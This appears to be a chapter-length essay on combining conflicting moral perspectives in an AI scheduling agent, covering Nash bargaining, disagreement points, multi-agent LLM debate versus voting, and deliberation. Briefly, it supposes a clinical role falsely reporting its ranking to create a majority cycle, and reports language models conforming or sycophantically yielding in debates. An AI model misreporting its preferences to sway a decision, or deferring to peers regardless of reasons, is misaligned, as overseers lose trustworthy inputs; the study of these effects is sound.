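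Under ordinary majority rule, a group with 51% of the delegates would win every vote without needing to negotiate. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, therefore prefer a vote that works as a lottery, in which an option with a third of the votes has a one-third chance of winning. Every vote then improves an option's chances, so even a small group of delegates has something to trade. In one version, the delegates negotiate as if the vote were a lottery, but the system adopts the option with the most votes.

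The hospital's parliament would have nine delegates, four of them clinical. If they all vote for their own favourite policies, the result is the proportional draw, which every role likes less than policy B. They would therefore all gain by agreeing to vote for B. But once the others have committed to B, the clinical delegates would do better to vote for A, which raises their expected score from 6 to about 7.8. The patient advocate's delegates have a similar temptation. If both groups give in, they end up with the draw again.

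This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking a deal that benefits both. A forum post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, raises the question of how the model would handle such dilemmas and blackmail between delegates. Binding agreements would solve the hospital's dilemma, but the parliamentary metaphor does not specify whether delegates can make them, or which of several possible deals they would reach.

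### The Nash product

Bargaining theory makes the negotiation precise. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version, each theory i has a score uᵢ(a) for every option and a score dᵢ for the *disagreement point*, the outcome if the theories fail to agree. An option is acceptable only if no theory scores it below the disagreement point. Among acceptable options, the solution is the one with the highest *Nash product*,

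(u₁(a) − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^wₙ,

where wᵢ is the theory's credence or any number proportional to it. The formula multiplies the theories' gains from agreement and lets a weightier theory's gain count more.

The rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, who in 1950 proved that, for equally weighted parties who can also agree on lotteries, it is the only one that meets four conditions:

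- Changing the units of one party's scores does not change the solution.
- No other available option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.
- Parties in identical positions get the same result.
- Removing an option that was not the solution does not change the solution.

In the hospital example, with every role's disagreement point set to zero, policy A scores 10⁴ × 1³ × 5² = 250,000. Policy B scores 6⁴ × 5³ × 6² = 5,832,000, and C scores 0 because the clinical role gains nothing from it. B wins, although A has the higher weighted sum.

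This is because maximising the product is the same as maximising a weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, so for a given weight, doubling a small gain counts as much as doubling a large one. The patient advocate's gain under A is a fifth of its gain under B, which, with a weight of 3, divides A's product by 125. The rule therefore lies between the weighted sum and maximin.

Multiplying all the clinical scores by 0.8 made the weighted sum switch from A to B. Here, it multiplies every product by 0.8⁴, or 0.4096. A falls to 102,400 and B to about 2,389,000, but B's product is still about 23 times A's. Rescaling one role's scores can't change the winner, provided that its score for the disagreement point changes in the same way, so the roles need no common unit. Splitting a theory into two identical copies and dividing its credence between them doesn't affect the result either, because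 x² × x² = x⁴.

The product rule works badly when a gain is zero. If we added a perspective with a tiny weight that gained nothing from B, B's product would fall to zero, as C's does. Raising that gain slightly above zero would restore almost all of the product. A perspective with almost no weight can therefore block an agreement merely because it is exactly indifferent between the option and the disagreement point.

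### Choosing the disagreement point

When people bargain, the disagreement point is what would happen if the talks failed. There is no such fact for moral theories, since only one agent is making the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including each theory's worst available outcome, a random draw among the theories weighted by credence, and doing nothing. The choice of disagreement point can change the result of the bargaining.

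| Disagreement point | Scores (clinical, advocacy, institution) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every role | 0, 0, 0 | 250,000 | 5,832,000 | 0 |
| Each role's lowest-scoring policy | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1,327,104 | 0 |
| Proportional draw | 5.78, 4.89, 4.22 | Not acceptable | Wins | Not acceptable |
| A doctor fills appointments by hand | 5, 0, 4 | 625 | 500 | Not acceptable |

In the last row, the doctor already pays attention to clinical risk, so the clinical role would lose little if the talks failed. It gains only 1 point from B but 5 from A. The patient advocate, who gets nothing from the present arrangement, gains even from A. If the three roles must choose one policy outright, A wins by 625 to 500. Raising the clinical role's disagreement score in the first row from 0 to 4.5, with the others still at zero, would be enough for A to win. Whoever chooses the disagreement point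 therefore has a lot of power over the outcome.

Bargaining usually resists fanaticism, because raising the stakes of one theory only rescales its scores. But if failure to agree would be disastrous according to a high-credence theory and hardly matter according to a low-credence one, the first theory's bargaining position is so weak that the outcome can still favor the second.

### What to bargain over

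When two theories rank two options in opposite orders, the Nash solution can be a lottery. If each theory's disagreement point is the option it ranks lower, and λ is the probability of choosing the option the first theory ranks higher, then the first theory's gain is proportional to λ and the second's to 1 − λ. The Nash solution maximises the product λ^p × (1 − λ)^(1 − p), where p is the credence in the first theory, and the maximum is at λ = p. If the credences are equal, the system tosses a fair coin, even if the choice is trivial according to one theory and vital according to the other.

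Bargaining over several issues at once allows trades between them. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a person called Jenny has equal credence in two theories and two decisions to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can donate money either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. The first theory cares mainly about the donation, the second mainly about not killing. These are their scores, with the first theory's score listed first:

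| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Donate to help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats the decisions separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, and the expected score is 0 under both theories. If she treats them as a single decision, the solution is to let two die and donate to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 under both. The second result is clearly better, but nobody can bargain over every decision in life at once, and any smaller grouping is partly arbitrary. The scheduling agent's designers would have to decide whether the roles bargain over single appointments, a month's worth or a permanent policy. Expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem as long as the decisions don't affect one another under any of the theories.

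Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also dislike how the rule treats compromise. Suppose a donor has equal credence in a theory that favours relieving poverty and one that favours animal welfare, and the good done is proportional to the money spent. Under the Nash approach, the donor can split the money equally, as many donors would, but giving everything to one cause on the toss of a coin is just as good. Few people who want to split their donations would accept that. In 2019 they tentatively preferred a version of expected choiceworthiness with normalized scores. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they leave open which of the two approaches is better.

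Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a *moral marketplace*, in which bargaining starts from a split of the agent's resources. Each theory's representative gets a share equal to the agent's credence in that theory, and the disagreement point is the outcome if each spends its share as it likes. The representatives make a deal only if it benefits them both, and they choose the deal that maximizes the Nash product. A donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming and 40% in one that favours soup kitchens would split her money 60–40. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would typically send all the money to one charity. For instance, if by each theory's standards its favoured charity is five times as good per dollar as the other, deworming gets everything.

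The marketplace departs from an even split when the theories' preferred projects cancel each other out. Suppose a donor has equal credence in two theories, one favouring a fertility charity and the other a contraception charity. Both also assign some value to mosquito nets. If f, c and m are the shares of her money for the three causes, the first theory's score is 10f − 10c + 3m and the second's is −10f + 10c + 3m. Splitting the money evenly between the first two causes gives both theories 0. Spending it all on nets gives both 3, so the representatives agree on nets. In the hospital example, the roles would start from the proportional draw and agree on B. Bargaining from a definite starting point still requires grouping decisions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues consider the main challenge for bargaining approaches.

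### Which compromise people prefer

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the compromises produced by the weighted sum or by the Nash product. Participants imagined a health department considering three proposals, each of which would benefit three groups to different degrees, and had to choose the "best compromise". Depending on the scenario, the proposals would shorten waits or journeys, reduce the cost of a visit or lengthen lives.

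In one scenario with three groups of equal size, one proposal saves two groups $101 per visit and the third $1, while another saves each group $51. The first proposal has the higher sum, 203 against 153, but the second has the higher product, 132,651 against 10,201.

The participants were paid online workers in the United States who had passed a test on reading charts, which only 646 of 3,239 applicants did. There were 102 in each of four conditions. One group saw a bar chart in which the largest area marked the highest sum, another a three-dimensional chart in which the largest volume marked the highest product, a third both charts, and a fourth only the numbers. In 18 scenarios where the two rules disagreed, participants chose as follows:

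| | Nash product's choice | Weighted sum's choice |
|---|---|---|
| With one or both charts | 67–76% | 11–18% |
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% |

Random guessing would give each rule 33%. Participants preferred the Nash product even when they saw the chart designed to display the sum. Many participants without charts seem to have struggled. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42% of them chose it, compared with 64% to 76% of those who saw charts.

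The main scenarios used only the values 1, 51 and 101. With equal groups, the rules can then clearly disagree only when one proposal gives two groups 101 and the third 1, and another gives every group 51. The 18 scenarios therefore mostly repeat one trade-off, in which maximin would make the same choice as the Nash product. A second set with random values between 1 and 101 showed the same trend, and participants also preferred the Nash product in a separate comparison with maximin. But with some settings of the penalty, a sum with a penalty for inequality never disagreed with the Nash product in the main scenarios, so the experiment cannot distinguish these two rules.

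The results support the Nash product as a description of what people consider a fair compromise between equal groups. They are less informative about moral theories, which may have unequal credences and no natural disagreement point. How often the choice of rule matters varies widely. Moore and colleagues roughly estimate that the two rules disagree in about 15% of cases in Value Kaleidoscope, a project that lists values for and against everyday actions, but in only 0.7% of cases from Moral Machine, a worldwide survey about whom a self-driving car should save.

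Moore and colleagues asked language models the same questions, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the Nash product more strongly than people did. When the rules agreed, GPT-4 did no better than chance at choosing the option both recommended in the main scenarios, unless the prompt described how to calculate the product. Claude 3 behaved similarly, and smaller models did worse. GPT-4 could apply either rule when asked directly, so poor arithmetic probably did not cause its failures. All these models are now several generations old.

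## Debate against voting on questions with a right answer

Researchers can measure whether discussion improves a group's decisions by using factual questions, because the answers can be checked. Experiments on compromises can show which outcome people prefer, but there is no right answer to compare it with. In most experiments with factual questions, researchers have several copies of a language model discuss each question and compare the result with a plain majority vote. Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority voting when the errors are about facts.

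### The protocol and its cost

In *multi-agent debate*, several language-model agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. A typical debate has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent receives the question again, together with its own latest answer and those of the other agents. The prompt asks it to treat these as advice and give a revised answer.
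3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A majority vote on the last answers decides.

A debate with five agents and three rounds requires 5 + 3 × 5 = 20 answers, while a plain vote needs only the five from step 1. Debate also makes the prompts longer, because each agent reads four other answers per round, for a total of 60 over three rounds. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that this reading load grows with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents would read 270 answers in three rounds.

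A debate between five agents should therefore be compared with a vote among twenty. If each agent is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a vote among five is right 68% of the time and a vote among twenty 81%, with ties broken by a coin toss. Few experiments give the vote that many agents. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, reviews several that compare debate with a well-prompted single model or with repeated sampling, and concludes that debate does not consistently do better on tasks with known answers.

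### Separating the vote from the debate

Since a debate usually ends in a vote, its advantage over a single agent could come entirely from the vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this by comparing debate with a majority vote on the first answers of the same number of agents. The experiments used five copies of a small model and seven sets of questions: arithmetic, school mathematics, professional medicine, formal logic, completing a text, common sense, and choosing the more helpful or harmless of two texts. In the decentralised version of debate, every agent reads all the other agents' answers. In the sparse version, each agent reads only some of them, and in the centralised version, one agent collects the answers and writes the updated answer.

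| Average accuracy over seven tasks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Decentralised debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Decentralised debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Centralised debate, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote had the highest average for both models, although it used a third as many answers as a two-round decentralised debate. More rounds lowered the averages for decentralised debate.

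For Qwen, the vote's lead came from the two mathematical tasks. The vote got 99% of the arithmetic questions right and the two-round decentralised debate got 76%. On the other five tasks, this debate averaged about 70% and the vote 69%. For Llama, the vote also had a small lead on those five tasks.

Debate sometimes scored higher than voting on the task of choosing between two texts, where the answer key is a human annotator's preference, but both methods did too close to guessing for the comparison to mean much. Llama's best debate scored 54.0% and its vote 49.7%. Guessing would score 50%, and with 300 pairs, chance alone can easily move a score by three points.

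The method researchers use to extract final answers can also change whether voting or debate scores higher. Choi and colleagues told every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format. On the school mathematics questions, Qwen's vote then scored 94.0% and its two-round debate 88.7%. When they used an earlier study's extraction method, the vote fell to 67.0% and the debate to 75.3%. Some of the reported benefits of debate may therefore come from agents writing their answers in a format that a program can extract more easily.

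These models are small and old, but a few larger ones gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on school mathematics and the best debate 94.0%, and both scored 86.7% on text completion. With three GPT-4 agents on four tasks, no debate beat the vote by more than one percentage point.

### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight, and its *belief* in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. An agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one has a 60% belief in the right answer, and gives it 60% of the time. After each round, the agent counts the answers it has read, including its own, and adds each answer's count to that answer's weight.

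Suppose five identical agents start with these weights. Three of their five answers will be right on average, so an agent can expect its weights to become 6 and 4, and its belief to stay at 0.6. In any particular debate, its belief may go up or down:

| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.6 |
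| 4 | 26% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.8 |

The new beliefs, weighted by these probabilities, average exactly 0.6, and the same holds in every later round. This makes the process a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value however it has gone so far, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Debate can correct a group's wrong answer or lead it away from a right one, and in this model the two effects cancel out.

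Debate can even make the final vote less accurate. Before the debate, the five agents answer independently, and their majority is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, they have all read the same five answers and share the same new belief, so if most of the first answers were wrong, all five agents lean towards the error. A vote after that round is right only 66.7% of the time, averaged over the table's six cases.

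The martingale result requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. This condition holds when identical agents all read one another. It generally fails when they are arranged in a ring and read only their neighbours, although in tests on formal logic, the results of such a sparse debate came close to the prediction. The theory also treats each answer as a single vote, so a careful proof and a lucky guess change the reader's belief equally.

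Real agents did not always follow the theory. Choi and colleagues report that average accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round, and for most tasks it did. But Qwen agents got 81% of the arithmetic questions right when working alone and an average of only 54% in the first round of debate. In school mathematics, the average fell from 87% to 77%. These two tasks account for the vote's lead for Qwen. The martingale explains why debate might not help, but it does not predict that agents will lose right answers by debating, as they seem to have done here.

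### When reasons count as evidence

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite result from different assumptions. In the paper's model, an agent is unsure how to interpret the question. It reads each peer's full response, estimates how likely that response would be under each possible interpretation, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

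For example, suppose an agent considers two understandings of a question equally likely, one right and one wrong. Two peers give the wrong answer for vague reasons, and each of their responses is 1.5 times as likely under the wrong understanding as under the right one. A third peer gives a derivation that is ten times as likely under the right one. The odds in favour of the right understanding are 10/(1.5 × 1.5), or about 4.4 to 1, so the agent gives it a probability of 82%. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer 2–1.

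Hu and colleagues prove that debate is more accurate than a vote on the first answers under these conditions:

- The right understanding leads to correct answers more often than any other, and also makes the question itself more likely.
- No agent rules out any understanding from the start.
- Given an understanding, the agents' responses are independent of one another.
- At least one first response is more likely under the right understanding than under any other. This response is the *seed* of correct reasoning.

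The main difference from the martingale model, in which every answer adds one to a tally, is that a response with good reasons can outweigh several others. The last condition guarantees that the debate starts with at least one such response. Yoa and colleagues consider the two theories compatible. On their account, debate is neutral when information flows symmetrically between similar agents, and it can correct errors when an agent contributes a recognisably better answer.

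The requirement that agents recognize the right argument is hard to meet. If they share a misconception, a wrong argument may seem more natural to all of them, and the same updating will spread the error. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that responses may not be independent if agents copy one another, which is hard to avoid once they have read each other's answers.

In the experiments, seven copies of a model judged other models' answers or solved reasoning problems, with up to ten rounds of debate. Debate was more accurate than a vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, less accurate in six, and equal in one. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only proprietary model tested, debate was more accurate on all six datasets, by about two percentage points on average. Results for the smaller models varied more. With Llama, debate was two points more accurate than the vote on one dataset and almost eight points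 less accurate on another. Many of the differences are smaller than the margins of error, and the vote used only seven answers, while a full debate produced up to 77.

The agents' errors also became linked in the experiments. On one dataset, most panels were either entirely right or entirely wrong by the second round. Further discussion within a unanimous panel is unlikely to help, and the debates ended when everyone agreed. Hu and colleagues also tested a rule that stops debate on a whole dataset when the distribution of correct judges hardly changes for two rounds. Under this rule, debate stopped after two to eight rounds, and accuracy fell by at most about one point. But the rule depends on knowing how many judges are right, so using it on new questions would require a sample with known answers.

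### Protecting right answers and mixing agents

If debate is neutral because right and wrong answers spread equally well, a designer can try to favour the right ones. Choi and colleagues first tested an ideal case, in which an agent that has given the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. Qwen's average accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%, compared with 76.9% for voting. Nobody can use this method in practice, because it requires knowing the answer in advance, but the result shows how much accuracy debates lose when agents abandon right answers.

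They then used the majority's answer as a substitute for the right one. In one version, an agent that agrees with the previous round's majority keeps its answer. In the other, each agent adopts the majority's answer with 30% probability. Both improved on ordinary debate, but their best averages were about 76%, slightly below the plain vote. Since both rely on a vote, it is not surprising that they came close to its accuracy but did not exceed it.

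Another approach is to make the agents less alike. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist, for the medical questions. The best debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. On school mathematics, with personas such as a mathematician and an economist, the vote scored 93.7% and debate 89.0%. Personas may change which points an agent raises, but copies of one model still have the same knowledge and many of the same blind spots.

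Mixing different models has more potential. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) finds that it was the main source of improvement in some studies. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), pairs of models gave each other one round of feedback. After the debate, both models were more accurate than single models in 19 of 21 settings, with an average improvement of about 7%. But a comparison with single models cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of a second opinion, so a vote among several different models might have done as well.

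Debate cannot give even strong models information that none of them has. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested three GPT-5.5 agents, acting as sceptic, advocate and expert, who debated for two rounds about whether the supplied evidence supported a claim. All three had the same evidence, so no agent could contribute a missing source. The panel was not consistently better or worse than a single agent. In a hospital, an agent with the laboratory results and another with the patient's history would have more to tell each other than two agents reading the same file.

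### Ending with a vote or a consensus

The rule for ending a debate also matters. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven such rules in debates between three personas of Llama 3 8B. Under the four voting rules, the agents discussed the question for three rounds before they could vote on the proposed solutions. Under the three consensus rules, the debate ended as soon as more than half, more than two thirds, or all of the agents accepted one solution. Because the agents debated under all seven rules, the experiment does not compare debate with voting alone.

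| Task | One agent reasoning step by step | Voting rules | Consensus rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder specialist knowledge | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Questions that are hard to look up | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning in several steps | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except in reading comprehension, where the score includes partial credit. On average, consensus scored 2.8 points higher than voting on the three knowledge tasks, while voting scored 13.2 points higher on the three reasoning tasks. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that requiring agreement catches individual factual errors, while voting lets the agents explore several lines of reasoning. But voting's large advantage comes from reading comprehension and murder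 mysteries, and in the third reasoning task it was only 0.2 points.

The agents also talked for longer under voting, averaging 3.38 rounds compared with 1.42 under consensus, so the length of the discussion could explain some of the difference between the two rules. A separate test on the multi-step questions gives some evidence against this, because more rounds before a vote slightly reduced accuracy. More agents slightly increased it. The test did not cover the murder mysteries, where the difference between the rules was largest.

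A language model's habits can interfere with a decision rule. Approval voting, which lets each agent vote for as many solutions as it likes, failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents often approved everything. These failures lowered its scores, so the averages in the table exclude approval voting. When the reading comprehension text did not contain an answer, consensus worked better than voting, especially if it had to be unanimous.

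Accuracy also increased by up to 3.3% when every agent drafted its own solution before reading the others', and by up to 7.4% under a procedure that limited communication while the agents improved a shared answer. These gains fit the jury theorem's independence condition.

### Debating only when it may help

Many questions do not need a debate, and newer systems try to identify those that do. *ARMOR-MAD* first compares independent answers from several different models. The models debate only if these answers do not agree well enough, and they stop once they converge. For example, if five agents agree on 70% of questions and debate the rest for three rounds, they generate an average of 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 9.5 answers per question, instead of the 20 needed to debate every question.

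In the system of Yoa and colleagues, one agent, the leader, first answers alone. The system then checks how confident the model was in each token (a word or word fragment) of its final answer. If any token had a low probability, or the probability was spread across many alternatives, the leader consults one peer at a time, stopping as soon as it is confident. The first peer looks for errors, the second offers support, and an optional third acts as an expert. On a range of reasoning tests, the system used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent, and the researchers report accuracy comparable to that of full multi-agent systems.

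They also prove that accuracy rises above the leader's alone by at least the share of questions on which the leader is unsure, times the probability that a consulted peer offers correct reasoning, times the improvement from reading it. If these are 30%, 50% and 20 percentage points, accuracy rises by at least three points. The proof assumes that consulting peers does no harm on average when none of them offers correct reasoning. This may not hold, since agents can persuade one another of wrong answers.

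Both triggers miss some errors. Five copies of a model can agree on the same wrong answer, and a leader can be confidently wrong. When agents disagree, the majority may be mistaken. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports research in which a classifier decided when a minority's answer should replace the majority's, and was right about 81% of the time when it intervened. The paper also cites experiments with logic puzzles in which pressure from the majority suppressed independent corrections. Storing the agents' first answers therefore makes sense, so that a later check can still find a correct answer that the agents abandoned during the debate.

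For factual questions, a vote among independent answers is the better default. Debate takes more computation, and is most likely to be worth it when the agents disagree, have different information and can recognise a good argument.

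## Deliberation when the conflict is about values

The hospital's choice between policies A, B and C has no correct answer to check against, so we can't use accuracy to judge whether discussion helped the roles. Discussion can still do several things that a vote on the original options cannot.

Deliberation can correct factual errors behind the scores. Suppose the clinical role scores policy C at 0 because it expects many of the patients who wait longer to get worse, but the hospital's records show that few do. The role might then raise its score for C to 4. C's weighted total would rise from 34 to 50, just behind B's 51, even though no one's values had changed.

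Discussion can also produce new options. The patient advocate may explain that it scores policy A at 1 mainly because patients in hourly jobs lose pay when they have to come in at short notice. Someone can then propose policy E, which keeps A's order but gives two days' notice and offers evening appointments. If the roles score E at 9, 7 and 6, two of them prefer it to B and the institution scores both equally. No aggregation rule could have chosen E, because it wasn't on the original list. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) describes an attempt to train this skill. Two copies of a language model take opposing personas and look for a solution that benefits both, while another model scores the result. Training made the model much better at resolving conflicts, but since one model wrote both sides, real opponents might not accept its solutions.

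Finally, exchanging reasons can narrow a dispute. The roles may find they agree that patients in serious danger should be seen first, and that the burden of waiting should count for everyone else. They would then disagree only about how high a patient's risk must be to take priority.

### Reasons that the losing side could accept

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas's argument for discussion doesn't depend on it producing better results. In his view, a rule is justified only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free discussion, in which all have an equal chance to speak and only the better argument counts. Similarly, List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, reports wide agreement among political philosophers that democratic decisions need both voting and reasoned, well-informed discussion, under conditions of equality and respect, among the people who make them or must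 live with them.

A patient who has to wait longer under policy B learns little from hearing that it beat A by 5 votes to 4. The hospital could instead tell her that a delay might permanently harm other patients, and that it orders everyone else by how much waiting would burden them. She may still prefer policy C, but she could accept this reason from someone who takes her interests seriously.

The usual objection is that power and eloquence shape real discussions. In a hospital, doctors have the records, the technical vocabulary and the authority, while a patient who describes months of pain may seem to offer only an anecdote. People who give up arguing can look as if they agree. A defender of Habermas can reply that his ideal is what lets us criticise such a discussion. But the reply means that agreement alone doesn't justify a decision, and that we need to know how the participants came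 to agree.

### Single-peaked preferences

Discussion may help even if the participants never agree, because it may bring their rankings closer to being *single-peaked*. Rankings are single-peaked if all the options can be placed on one line so that each perspective's support falls as you move away from its favourite in either direction. The hospital's policies fit on the line A, B, C, ordered by how much weight they give to the harm of waiting relative to clinical risk. The clinical role's favourite is at one end, the patient advocate's is at the other, and the institution's is in the middle.

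With three options, single-peakedness means that nobody ranks the middle one last. This rules out a majority cycle:

1. Suppose that majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.
2. Any two majorities overlap, so at least one perspective prefers both A to B and B to C. It ranks C last.
3. By the same reasoning, some perspective ranks A last and another ranks B last.
4. But B is in the middle, so nobody ranks it last, and the cycle is impossible.

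The line is also why B is the Condorcet winner. If each of the nine units of weight is placed at its favourite option, four are at A, two at B and three at C, so the fifth unit along the line, the median, is at B. The five units at B and C prefer B to A, and the six at A and B prefer B to C. The same argument works for any single-peaked profile with an odd number of equal votes.

Earlier, the clinical role created a cycle by falsely claiming to rank B last, which made the profile no longer single-peaked. One way to measure how close a group is to being single-peaked is to find the largest share of the group whose rankings fit on one line. In the hospital, this share is nine out of nine with the true rankings and seven out of nine with the false claim.

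Political scientists have used deliberative polls to test whether discussion increases this share. A sample of citizens fills in a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small moderated groups, questions experts, and fills in the questionnaire again. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2012) compared preferences before and after such polls and found that they moved closer to single-peakedness. The increase was larger on less prominent issues, perhaps because people had not yet settled what those issues were about, and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants seem to have moved towards agreement on what the question was, and List and colleagues add that the increase was not merely a by-product of agreement on the answer. However, a before-and-after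 comparison can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the briefing material.

Agreeing to order the options on a single line, by how they balance risk and cost, can also exclude someone's concern. The institution, for example, might care mostly about whether patients can predict when the hospital will call them, which has little to do with that balance. If the group considers both issues, the options may no longer fit on one line, and cycles become possible again.

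### Order and stubbornness in moral debates

*Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) studied whether language models narrow their disputes in this way or whether one of them gives in. It used 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was to blame. These were the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated them in pairs. The two models in each pair first gave their verdicts independently. If they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds.

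GPT and Gemini disagreed at first on 464 posts. Gemini then changed its verdict on 412 posts and GPT on only 6. They eventually agreed on 290 of the disputed posts, settling on GPT's original verdict in at least 284. Claude also gave way to GPT on 282 posts, while GPT gave way to Claude on 31. When Claude was paired with Gemini, the two changed their verdicts about equally often. GPT's first verdict cleared the person who wrote the post about 80% of the time, compared with just over half the time for the other two models. A panel that includes GPT will therefore tend to be lenient, whatever the quality of GPT's arguments.

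The pattern changed when the models took turns and the second read the first's answer before giving its own. GPT agreed immediately in nearly 90% of cases when Claude went first, but Claude agreed immediately in only about 40% when GPT went first. They had agreed in 66% of cases when neither saw the other's answer.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen combined all the debates in one statistical model. It estimates the factor by which the odds of a verdict increase when the debating model gave that verdict in the previous round, and when the verdict appears in other answers. A factor of 1 means no effect.

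| Model | It gave this verdict in the previous round | Each time the verdict appeared in earlier rounds | Each time it has already appeared in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 1.29 | 8.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.49 | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 1.01 | 5.21 |

When one other model has just given a verdict that GPT would otherwise give half the time, GPT gives it about 90% of the time. Claude, in the same position, gives it only 51% of the time. GPT seems to follow the previous speaker until it has given its own verdict, and then to keep that verdict. GPT can read its partner's explanation in both formats, so the quality of the reasons can't account for the difference.

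The instructions also affected how often GPT changed its verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen originally told the models to prioritize the correct verdict. When they instead asked for a balance between correctness and consensus, GPT changed its verdict 18 times as often against Gemini and five times as often against Claude. But agreement between GPT and Claude rose only from 90.6% to 93.8%. Because the models answered at the same time, they sometimes swapped positions. Each experiment ran only once, and newer versions of all three models now exist.

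### Copies that talk themselves into a harsher verdict

Discussion can change moral verdicts even when every participant is a copy of the same model. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), six models rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model did this alone and in groups of two or three copies, which discussed the case for six rounds and tried to reach a consensus.

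In dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to save five, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups. For Gemma 3, they were about 5.2 times as high, while GPT-4.1 showed a significant increase only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas with indirect harm, such as flipping a switch.

One sample discussion concerns a parent in wartime who must hand over one of two children to an enemy doctor or lose both. Over six messages, the two agents rate handing over one child at 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The first agent cites the coercion and the wish to save one child as its reasons for moving from 2 to 4, but its first message had already mentioned both. Nearly every reply begins by praising the previous message.

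The agents also ended well above both of their opening ratings. In classical theories of opinion change, people replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them, so a group can never move outside its starting range. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that groups of agents from some model families do move outside it. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* offers a related theory, which predicts that a group will switch to a shared bias once conformity passes a threshold that depends on the models' initial bias and the randomness of their answers.

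The shift that Keshmirian and colleagues found is concerning because it happened without any new facts or perspectives. It also means a hospital could test each agent alone, find its judgments acceptable, and still get different judgments from the group. A utilitarian might still welcome the shift, and human groups show a similar one.

The cause is unclear. Keshmirian and colleagues report that groups became more impartial, but most of their estimates for individual models point towards less impartiality. Five of the six models became more willing to accept direct harm. The experiment also didn't test whether a single agent that argued with itself for six rounds would shift just as much. An agent working alone wrote only one argument, while agents in groups read several rounds of text.

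### Artificial consensus

When agents representing different values give way to one another, a perspective can also disappear from the result without anyone noticing. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) uses the term *artificial consensus* for cases where agents back the same option regardless of the values they are supposed to represent, and tests whether using different models for different perspectives reduces it.

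Three agents debated three policy options. Each agent presented one option, criticised the others and replied to criticism. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and separately ranked the options, each instructed to judge by a particular value, such as security, simplicity or performance. In the baseline, one small model, Mistral-7B, played every part. In the mixed version, each evaluator used a different small model, and the debaters used three of those seven. Each of the two topics, child welfare and housing, had 25 baseline runs and 35 mixed runs.

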